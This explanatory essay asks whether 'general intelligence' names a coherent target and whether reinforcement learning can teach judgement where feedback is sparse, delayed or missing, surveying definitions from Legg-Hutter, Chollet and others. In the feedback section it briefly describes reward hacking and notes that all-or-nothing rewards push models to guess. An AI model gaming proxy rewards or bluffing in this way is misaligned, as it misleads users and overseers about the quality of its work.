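# Whether general intelligence is a coherent target, and whether reinforcement learning can teach judgement without direct feedback

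## What do general intelligence, judgement and feedback mean?

General intelligence is the ability to do, or learn to do, a wide range of tasks. Psychologists use the term to describe people, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use it to describe a goal of their field. An AI system with general intelligence, usually judged by comparison with people, is called artificial general intelligence (AGI). AI researchers disagree about how wide the range of tasks has to be, and some doubt that the term refers to any single thing an engineer could try to build.

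Reinforcement learning is one of the main methods for training AI systems. A system tries actions and receives a score for them, called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system towards the actions that scored higher. This is easiest when the score is quick and accurate. People value good judgement highly in hiring, diplomacy and research funding, but these fields rarely provide quick, accurate scores.

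The first question is whether "general intelligence" names a single thing that can be defined and reached. The second is whether a machine can learn by reinforcement to decide well under uncertainty when the results of its decisions come rarely, late or never. Both involve transfer, which means applying ability learned in training to tasks that were not part of it. If ability is general, a system could learn judgement where feedback is plentiful, as in programming, and apply it in fields that have none. Otherwise, developers may have to teach judgement separately in each field, and it is hard to see how they could do that without feedback.

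For example, a grants officer at a research foundation has two applications and enough money for one. An established laboratory wants to improve an existing test for a crop disease. A small new group wants to look for a cure, which most specialists think is unlikely to exist. She funds one and sees its results some years later, but she never learns what the other would have done with the money. She has to make the same sort of choice again next month, before those results arrive.

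### Doing many things and learning many things

The definition of general intelligence can be met by already being able to do many things or by being able to learn them, and someone can be better at one than the other. For example, a person who speaks eight languages can do more today than a person who speaks one but could hold a conversation in any other after three months of lessons. The second person can learn more. Formal definitions of intelligence emphasise one ability or the other, or combine them.

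Suppose the officer moves from agriculture to archaeology. If general intelligence means being able to do many things, and she has it, she can already tell a promising excavation from a poor one. If it means being able to learn many things, she starts badly and improves. But she needs results to learn from, and the excavations she funds will take years to produce any, while the ones she rejects never will. So even a very fast learner can be stuck. She must either find some other source of correction or rely on what she learned in agriculture, which only works if judgement transfers.

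### Risk and uncertainty

Judgement here means choosing well when neither a rule nor a calculation from known probabilities and payoffs settles the choice. A clerk looking up a tax rate can follow a rule, and a casino setting the payout on a roulette number can calculate it. The grants officer can do neither, and economists and statisticians have given several accounts of what she lacks.

The oldest of these accounts, from the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), concerns probabilities. Knight used "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes over a group of similar instances is known, from calculation or past records. He used "uncertainty" for cases too nearly unique to be grouped in this way. An insurer can't tell which houses will burn down this year but can estimate how many in ten thousand will, so insuring them all together turns unpredictable losses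 into a steady cost. Knight therefore wrote that a measurable uncertainty "is not in effect an uncertainty at all". He drew the distinction to explain business profit, which on his theory comes from uncertainty that nobody can measure.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight set out three grounds on which a person might state a probability. The chance of rolling a six can be worked out from how the die is made, without throwing it. The chance of a fire in a building comes from records of other buildings that resemble it more or less closely. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory has neither basis, so he relies on his own estimate. He has no records of similar decisions from which to calculate the chance that the estimate is wrong. He still has some degree of confidence in it, and Knight thought the manufacturer's action would depend as much on that confidence as on the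 estimate itself.

Knight did not claim that the line was sharp. He conceded that nothing is wholly unique, and that anyone can make up a class of cases by being lax enough about what counts as similar. The grants officer could look up what share of her foundation's past grants led to anything useful, but that figure might help her very little in judging a search for a cure that most specialists think does not exist.

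Knight also conceded that the distinction makes no difference to how a person acts in a single decision, since he acts on the odds as he feels them either way. It matters much more for learning. A run of results shows whether the estimates were any good when the cases form a group, but otherwise a good result may reflect either good judgement or luck. Knight held that we cannot separate and measure the two, though grouping many decisions by the same person helps a little.

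He also had a view on transfer, although he did not call it that. He thought that one person's ability to judge the future course of events varies greatly with the kind of problem, and that different people excel at different kinds. In particular, he distinguished reading human nature from scientific judgement about the natural world. This was one economist's impression, and he had no measurements to support it.

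### Small worlds and large ones

An obvious reply to Knight is that the officer can put a probability on anything she likes. The statistician Leonard Savage gave this reply a mathematical form in 1954. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) explains that Savage set out consistency rules for choosing between gambles and proved that anyone who follows them acts as if she had given a probability to every possible state of the world and a value to every outcome, then picked the gamble with the highest expected value. These probabilities are subjective, so they need not rest on records, and two people can have different ones.

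Savage thought his theory should apply only in what he called a small world. The abstract of Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the term with two proverbs that Savage used. In a small world you can always look before you leap, but in a large world you cannot cross some bridges before you come to them.

The restriction comes from how Savage expected people to arrive at their probabilities. On Binmore's reading, a person starts from gut feeling, works out what she would believe after each piece of news that might reach her, and revises these beliefs until they no longer clash. She can only do this if she can list the possible news in advance. That is possible in principle for a game, which Binmore counts as a small world almost by definition, but not for research, where the result that matters most may be one that nobody thought to list. Binmore remarks that nobody would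 blame Newton for failing to consider that velocities near the speed of light cannot simply be added together.

Consistent beliefs can also be inaccurate. A gambler who feels lucky can bet on roulette in a perfectly consistent way using the wrong odds, and nothing in Savage's axioms would correct her. Binmore is arguing here against the view, which he describes as standard among economists, that Savage's theory is the rational way to choose in every situation. Those economists would not accept everything he says, but it is hard to deny the narrower point that an officer could hold perfectly consistent subjective probabilities about her applicants and still have poor judgement.

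### Prediction and judgement

So far the missing piece has been a probability, or a list of what might happen. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, look at the payoffs. In their model a person picks an action $x$ while the world is in some state $\theta$ that she does not know for certain, and the payoff is $u(x,\theta)$. A prediction $s$ tells her something about the state. She should then choose the action that maximises

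$$\int u(x,\theta)\,dF(\theta \mid s),$$

which is the average payoff, with each state weighted by how likely it is given the prediction. Ordinary decision theory takes the function $u$ as given. Agrawal and colleagues do not. They use "judgment" for the work of finding out what $u$ is, and they treat this as a costly activity that takes time and effort. Prediction is about what will happen, and judgement is about what it would be worth.

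Their main illustration is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Suppose, using invented figures, that a program predicts a 5% chance of fraud on a £100 purchase. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the bank £100, approving an honest one earns it £2, and refusing a fraudulent one costs nothing. Refusing an honest customer costs £10 on average, because some of them take their business elsewhere. Approval then has an expected value of 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 100, or −£3.10, while refusal has one of −0.95 × 10, or −£9.50, so the bank should approve. If refusing an honest customer costs only £1, the expected value of refusal is −£0.95 and the bank should refuse. The decision changes because the bank's view of that cost changes, even though the predicted chance of fraud is still 5%.

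They give a similar example from radiology. A program might give a mass in the liver a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being there at all. Someone still has to decide how much a biopsy, or leaving the patient alone, is worth in each case.

This use of the word is narrower than the one adopted above. Agrawal and colleagues would count an estimate of whether the cure exists as prediction, however weak its basis, whereas Knight would have called it judgement. The grants officer needs both, because she has to form some idea of each project's chances and decide how a slightly better test compares with a small chance of a cure. Much of what she draws on may be tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do or choose but cannot fully put into words.

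Agrawal and colleagues assume that only humans can do this second part because, when they wrote, there was no method for an AI system to work out a payoff function held by people, beyond some rudimentary experiments in closed environments. This is a premise of their model, which they don't test. The question about reinforcement learning is largely whether that premise still holds.

### Reinforcement learning

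The standard textbook of the field is *Reinforcement Learning* by Sutton and Barto (2018). *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) describes experiments with a simulated robot that can illustrate all of the field's basic vocabulary. The robot looks after eight plants on a ten-by-ten grid.

The *state* is the situation at a given moment: where the robot and the plants are, and how dry each plant is. An *action* is what the robot does next: step in one of four directions, water, or stay put. The *reward* is the number it receives after an action: 1 for watering a dry plant, -1 for watering a plant that is already wet, and -0.2 for spilling water on the floor. At every step there is a 5% chance that one of the plants dries out a little, so the task never ends. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. In modern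 systems it is usually a neural network, and training changes the numbers inside it.

The robot should not simply chase the next reward. Walking towards a distant plant earns nothing for several steps, which is no better than standing still. What training tries to increase is the *return*, the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones usually counting for less:

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

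Here $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, a robot that waters one dry plant now and a second two steps later has a return of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 from those three steps.

The same terms apply to a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The state is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the reward often comes only once the answer is complete. For some tasks a computer can work out the reward by itself, and this is called a *verifiable reward*. The usual example is a unit test. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. One test checks that it returns 9 for the list 3, 9, 2, and another checks that it returns −1 for the list −5, −1. A program that passes both gets a reward of 1, and any other program gets 0. A common mistake is to start the search from zero and look for anything bigger. A program with this fault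 passes the first test but fails the second, where it returns 0. With only the first test, it would have received the full reward. A verifiable reward can be checked automatically, but the check may not cover everything people wanted from the program.

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) list other rewards of this type: exact matches with a known answer in mathematics, and checks of citations against retrieved sources. They consider the method effective where such checks exist, but found that several widely cited improvements shrank or vanished when the trained and untrained models got the same number of attempts and were tested on questions they had not seen.

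One drawback they describe concerns judgement. On a set of factual questions, the Chinese company DeepSeek's model V3 left 480 unanswered, while R1, which had gone through reinforcement learning, left 81. R1 was more accurate on the questions both attempted (34.6% against 27.5%), but its accuracy on those only it attempted was modest. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else would push a model to answer more questions, because a guess never scores worse than admitting ignorance.

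### Kinds of feedback

A unit test returns a result within seconds, and the same result every time. Most feedback is slower, less consistent, or both.

| Feedback | What reaches the learner | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | A clear result straight after the action | A typist sees the wrong letter appear on the screen |
| Sparse | A result each time, but an informative one in only a few attempts | A program tries five hundred proofs of a theorem and a checker accepts one |
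| Delayed | A result long after the action that earned it | A forester finds out after thirty years whether a species suited the soil |
| Noisy | A result that mixes the quality of the decision with luck | A poker player makes the right bet and loses the hand |
| Proxy | A measurable stand-in for the result that matters | A school earns credit for its pupils' exam marks |
| Unobserved | Nothing, although the result matters | The robot waters the plants while the owners are away and nobody scores it |

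In reinforcement learning, *reward hacking* means raising a proxy reward without improving what it stands for. Similarly, a school can raise its pupils' marks by drilling them on past exam papers, even if they know no more than before.

Unobserved feedback is different from a reward of zero, though the two are easy to confuse. In the formal problem that Mohammedalamen and Bowling study, the robot's goal includes the rewards it cannot see. If a plant dies while the owners are on holiday, its death still counts, even though the robot gets no feedback. A robot trained to treat that missing feedback as a reward of zero would learn from a number that nobody measured.

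The grants officer faces several of these problems at once. Her results are delayed by years. They are also noisy, because a sound project can fail when a key researcher falls ill. If her foundation counts published papers instead of waiting, she is working with a proxy. The outcome of every project she turns down is unobserved. If she always chooses established laboratories over long shots, she will have no results from the long shots, and she could be wrong about them for thirty years without being able to tell from her records.

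## Do definitions of general intelligence describe the same thing?

Psychologists have proposed dozens of definitions of intelligence, and Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed many of them in *Universal Intelligence*. Alfred Binet, a pioneer of intelligence testing, thought the fundamental faculty was judgement, "otherwise called good sense". Herbert Woodrow emphasised learning, and defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". Legg and Hutter thought that most of the definitions had a common core, which they summarised by saying that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, whether a person, an animal or a program.

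Few people object to that sentence, but it doesn't specify which environments matter, how to weigh them, or whether learning a skill quickly counts for more than already having it. Four common definitions differ on these points.

### A sum over all environments

Legg and Hutter turned their sentence into a formula for the intelligence of an agent $\pi$:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

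Here $\mu$ is one environment, such as chess or a game of guessing coin tosses. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a random string of the same length almost always has high complexity.

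Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes ten bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes twenty has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter couldn't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They chose weights that favour agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

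Because of the weights, an agent that succeeds in fewer environments can get a higher score. Suppose, with invented figures, that only three environments existed, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. An agent that earned 0.9 in the simplest and nothing in the others would score 0.9/8, or about 0.11. An agent that earned nothing in the simplest and the maximum of 1 in each of the other two would score 1/32 + 1/1,024, or about 0.03.

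The weights also depend on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the machine adds at most a constant to any complexity, and that the constant is small for reasonable machines. But even twenty bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), anyone free to choose the machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on any one environment they like.

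Another limitation is that the sum includes only rewards that reach the agent, so it leaves out the projects that the grants officer turned down.

### The efficiency of learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC series of AI tests, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argues that a developer can buy any amount of skill at a given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, and end up with a system that can do nothing else. He defines intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. With the notation slightly simplified, his formula is

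$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} \Pr(C)\, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

The average runs over the tasks $T$ in a chosen scope. For each task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value we place on solving it. $C$ is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $\Pr(C)$ is its probability. $P_T$ is the system's priors, the share of the solution it had at the start, and $E_{T,C}$ is its experience, the relevant new information it took in during training. $GD_{T,C}$ is the generalisation difficulty, a number between 0 and 1 that is high when the simplest solution that worked in training would need a lot of rewriting to work afterwards.

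Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A program learns that the point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, at −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill level on a task whose generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both. The first started with 0.1 of the solution and took in another 0.2 from training, so its score is 0.5/(0.1 + 0.2), or about 1.7. The second started with 0.6 and took in 0.3, so its score is 0.5/(0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.6. By this measure, the first is about three times as intelligent as the second, even though they are equally skilled at the task.

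Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet argues against looking for an absolute scale of intelligence. He thinks people should choose the scope and the values, calls it "conceptually unsound" to aim at AGI in an absolute sense, and recommends using the range of tasks that matter to humans. He doesn't claim that his definition is the only valid one.

He also distinguishes the score a task gives each response from the feedback the learner receives, which may be partial, late or absent. The grants officer's situation therefore fits his definition, although the numbers it requires would be very hard to estimate.

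### Levels of performance and the value of work

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels that grade a system by performance and by generality. A "Competent" system matches the median skilled adult across most tasks, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone (summarised in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*). The DeepMind researchers placed the chatbots of the time below Competent, at "Emerging". A narrow system can still rate highly on performance, and they classed the Go program AlphaGo as a narrow Virtuoso.

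*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes "general" as covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Learning is therefore one requirement among many, whereas Chollet equates it with intelligence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that this scheme treats a system as either narrow or general, and they proposed five degrees of generality instead, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports.

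OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) quote this alongside a much more precise test from a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft: whether the system could generate $100 billion in profit. A company might meet that test with a narrow product that many people wanted.

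A single system could meet one of these definitions and fall short of another. Suppose a program does most office jobs better than the people who hold them, because its developers trained it on each job separately, but takes far longer than a child to learn a new card game. It would meet the charter's definition if office jobs made up most of the economy's valuable work, but it would do badly on Chollet's measure. On DeepMind's levels, it would have expert performance on many tasks but fail at learning new skills, which the definition of "general" explicitly includes. Whether it qualified under the Microsoft agreement would depend on sales.

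Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tried something similar with real systems. He took the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definition. Only the definition based on performance supported the claim. Definitions based on learning efficiency or on a profile of human mental abilities, such as the ten-ability battery of Dan Hendrycks and others, did not. He could not reach a verdict under the economic definition without evidence about which jobs the systems could take over. He did all the scoring himself, and his evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may be out of date, but it is much harder to dispute that the definitions can give different answers about the same system.

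### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began to release its language model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, replied with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which pointed out that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists.

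The Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's employment test requires machines to do the jobs people are paid for. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Many of these tests had never been tried on Astra, and for the imitation game the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. A system could also pass the imitation game and fail the coffee test, because conversation doesn't require handling objects.

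The best evidence for Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives two main scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both are for the same model on the same games, but with different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model, which controls, among other things, what the model remembers between moves.

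With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The choice of harness has a larger effect than the reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
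| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had complained about the Standard conditions before Astra came out. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it reported that the official harness threw away the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize later found a larger difference in its own runs of Astra.

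Astra's two scores are useful for different purposes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement. The 99.9% score seems the better guide to what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI provides. Chollet's definition includes memory in intelligence, so it gives no reason to exclude those features. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness too. Both sides accept the scores but disagree about what counts as part of the system.

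Even the higher score doesn't show whether Astra is AGI by Chollet's definition. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which is good evidence that it needs little experience with a new game. But Chollet's formula also divides by what the system knew beforehand, and Astra's earlier training gave it far more knowledge than anyone is born with. In 2019 he wrote that developers should not use such a test on systems with more prior knowledge than the test assumes.

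ARC Prize said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. It described the games as having fixed rules and closed-ended goals, so they leave out most of what makes the grants officer's work hard. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told the Australian Computer Society that the test measures only one part of general intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

Other researchers largely agree about what language models can do but disagree about whether that amounts to general intelligence. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since before the term was fashionable, says that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. Both could be right,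 because Agüera y Arcas is talking about the range of things a system can do and Bach is talking about how efficiently it learns.

### Four complaints about the term

Critics of "general intelligence" make at least four different complaints, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. A term is *vague* if it has borderline cases, as "bald" does. It is *ambiguous* if it has separate meanings, as "bank" does. A description is *contradictory* if nothing could satisfy it, like "the largest whole number". A quantity is *unmeasurable* if nobody could find out its value, even if that value is definite, as with the number of birds over Rome when Caesar died.

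The charge of ambiguity is well supported, but speakers can easily address it by saying which meaning they intend. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and concludes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. Because he states his definition, readers can judge it separately from his conclusion.

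The charge of contradiction applies to a narrower idea. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) considers a machine that can solve any problem. Such a machine is impossible because some problems have no general method of solution. For example, no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. But none of the four definitions above requires an AI to solve every problem. Yann LeCun objects more broadly and denies that even human intelligence is general, which is a claim about people as well as about the word "general".

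### Does generality depend on the choice of tasks?

Majumdar's main argument is that "AGI" has no meaning until someone specifies a set of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. He writes the generality of an agent $A$ as

$$\mathcal{G}_{\mu}(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\Pi(\tau, A; B)\right]$$

In this formula $\tau$ is a task, $\mu$ is now the distribution of tasks, $\Pi$ is the agent's score on a task, and $B$ is its budget of computing power, time and other resources. Generality is the average score, so it changes with $\mu$.

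Suppose a system scores 0.9 at translation and 0.1 at making coffee. Its average is 0.82 if nine tasks in ten are translation, but 0.18 if nine in ten are making coffee. A second system that scores 0.5 at both averages 0.5 in either case, so which system is more general depends on the distribution of tasks. Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI that don't specify this distribution are "not false but undefined".

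This seems right, and Chollet had already tied intelligence to a chosen scope in 2019. The point also applies to Legg and Hutter's definition, because its weights amount to a distribution over environments that depends partly on the reference machine. But a term can be relative to something and still be coherent. Speed is relative to a frame of reference, yet speed limits are clear because everyone knows they mean speed relative to the road.

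The distribution of tasks stops mattering if a system reaches the required score on every task in a set, because its average is then high enough whatever the weights. People would still have to agree on the set, but not on how often each task comes up. The relativity argument therefore applies most strongly to uneven systems, which are very good at some things and poor at others. Current AI models fit this description fairly well, which may be why people who agree about the test results can't agree about AGI.

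Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can take the AGI label away from a system. How much this matters depends on what "small" means, and he uses two measures. The first, total variation distance, measures how much probability moves from some tasks to others. If scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of the probability moves, the average can change by at most one percentage point. A system just above a threshold might fall below it, but that is true of any test with a pass mark. The second, Wasserstein distance, also takes account of how similar the tasks are. Slightly rewording every question counts as a small change on this measure, but it could ruin the average if the system can't cope with rewording. That would be a real weakness, but finding out whether a particular model has it requires testing.

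### Can anyone measure one system?

Majumdar's last result is that no computable procedure can certify AGI both soundly and completely. It relies on arguments like Rice's theorem, which establishes that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

The undecidability result has little bearing on measuring Astra. No program can decide for every program whether it sorts lists correctly, yet programmers have proved that particular sorting programs do. Testers can also measure something without certifying it. If they draw 1,000 tasks at random from an agreed distribution, stop each attempt after a fixed time and score it from 0 to 1, their average has a more than 98% chance of being within five percentage points of the true average. The undecidability result does matter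 for an AI system that keeps rewriting itself and relies on its own infallible proof that it is still general, which is an application Majumdar has in mind.

Legg and Hutter's measure can't be computed exactly because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute exactly. They call this the main drawback of their definition. The measure can be approximated, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) is an attempt to make it usable in practice. The objection that intelligence can't be measured therefore applies to the exact value of their measure, but not to DeepMind's levels or ARC-AGI-3 scores.

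Judgement is hard to score in practice because the testers with 1,000 tasks need a way to mark each answer. They can do that for games and programming problems, but for 1,000 grant decisions they would lack the same outcomes that the officer lacks.

### Interests and directions

Hanna and Bender think AGI's lack of a clear meaning benefits the people who use the term. They think definitions of AGI mostly serve the financial interests of the companies trying to build it. The promise of AGI attracts private investment and public money, and they say it also helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. They advise asking anyone who promises or threatens AGI which social or political problems they want to cover up.

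The events of September 2026 give this some support. TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and that Huang's announcement also advertised the Nvidia chips on which OpenAI had trained Astra. TNW adds that none of this makes Huang's claim false. Precise definitions can serve an interest too. The $100 billion profit test was the most precise definition of all, and two companies wrote it for their own contract. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that by the time Astra launched, Brockman was telling reporters that the term no longer had anything to do with the agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual idea.

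Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that researchers should choose more specific goals instead of AGI. They also worry that the shared term makes people think they agree when they don't. The definitions they collect do differ. Marcus's requires resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's, while another requires a machine to be better than the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

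One reply is that a goal can be vague and still give a direction. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area as a destination. A driver leaving Chicago can head west without knowing whether Santa Cruz counts as part of the Bay Area, because the exact border won't affect her route for a couple of thousand miles. Similarly, AI researchers in 2010 could make progress towards general intelligence without deciding whether it included the ability to make coffee.

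This is a good answer to the charge of vagueness, although it gets weaker as the driver gets closer. A driver who has promised to stop at the border needs to know where it is, and a company whose contract changes when it reaches AGI needs to know when that has happened. It is a much weaker answer to the charge of ambiguity. A driver leaving Ohio for Springfield needs to know before she sets off whether that means Illinois or Massachusetts, because they are in opposite directions. Definitions of general intelligence are not usually that far apart, and a model that learned new tasks faster would probably do better under all of them. But training a model on one office job after another would bring it closer to AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, while it might make no progress by Chollet's measure.

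## Is any mind general, or only specialised in ways we overlook?

Many definitions of AGI use people as the standard, which assumes that human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence "makes absolutely no sense", because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialised. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers the exchange.

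LeCun and Hassabis disagree about whether "general" is the right word for people, and therefore for a machine that matches them. They disagree less about what machines will eventually do. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. Fortune (2026) reports that Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, though not through models built exactly like today's. The Decoder reports that by Google's I/O conference in 2026, he thought it possible within five years.

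### The case that people are specialists

LeCun and three co-authors made the full argument in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which starts from evolution. Natural selection made people very good at what they needed to survive in the physical world, such as moving around and understanding what they see. These skills are very complicated, but they feel easy because they were vital. Walking is hard for robots, while chess, which most people find difficult, turned out to be much easier for computers. This pattern is called Moravec's paradox.

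They also argue that people cannot see the gaps in their own abilities because they rarely attempt things they are incapable of. Bats, for example, navigate by echoes far better than humans can. LeCun adds that mathematicians once made careers of calculating tables of logarithms, a job that computers now do far better.

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. The best programs play far better than he does, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at it. LeCun attributes this to memory, because a player has to explore a branching tree of possible moves and a brain can't hold enough of it.

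People who call human intelligence general might mean that an average educated adult can do many kinds of things, or that humans can specialise in any task, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues think both claims are circular, because anyone making them defines "general" by what humans can do and then finds that humans fit the definition. If so, a definition of AGI modelled on people describes a specialised intelligence but calls it general.

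The Carlsen example seems weak because it concerns how well people play chess, while generality concerns how many different things they can do. LeCun points out that a $30 gadget can beat a person at chess, but the gadget can only play chess, while the person can also cook dinner and read a contract.

The argument from evolution is better, but its difficulty is that people have gone far beyond what they evolved to do. Hassabis says it is amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the 747. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt very well, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. They would have to define that range so broadly to include aircraft design that "specialised" would mean very little. They could reply that human memory can just about cope with chess because people invented it for each other to play. That would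 not explain how astronomers learned to predict the orbits of the planets, which nobody designed to suit human minds.

The claim about blind spots is the hardest to assess. People almost certainly have some, but we can't list tasks that no one has thought of, so it is hard to say how many blind spots people have or whether they matter.

### General and universal

Hassabis's main reply is that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning, but argues that brains and large AI models could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He says this is because both are approximately Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory that can run any program.

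Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are not general in this sense either. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but they don't think the question matters, because people have finite memory, time and attention. Under those limits, they say, a person can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Counting the rules a mind could learn gives only weak support to the view that every mind is specialised. Suppose a rule has to give a yes or no answer for every combination of ten yes/no features. There are 1,024 combinations and therefore $2^{1024}$ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. No brain could learn more than a minute fraction of them, but almost all of them are patternless lists of answers that nobody would ever want to learn. The fraction of possible rules that people can learn is therefore a poor guide to the fraction of useful tasks they can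 learn.

Hassabis's argument has a gap too, because a machine that can run any program may be unable to find the right one. An ordinary laptop is approximately a Turing machine, but it can't play chess until somebody installs a chess program. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, are also only approximately Turing machines. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) note in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that transformers are not fully equivalent to Turing machines even when they write out their reasoning, because they can only take a limited amount of text into account.

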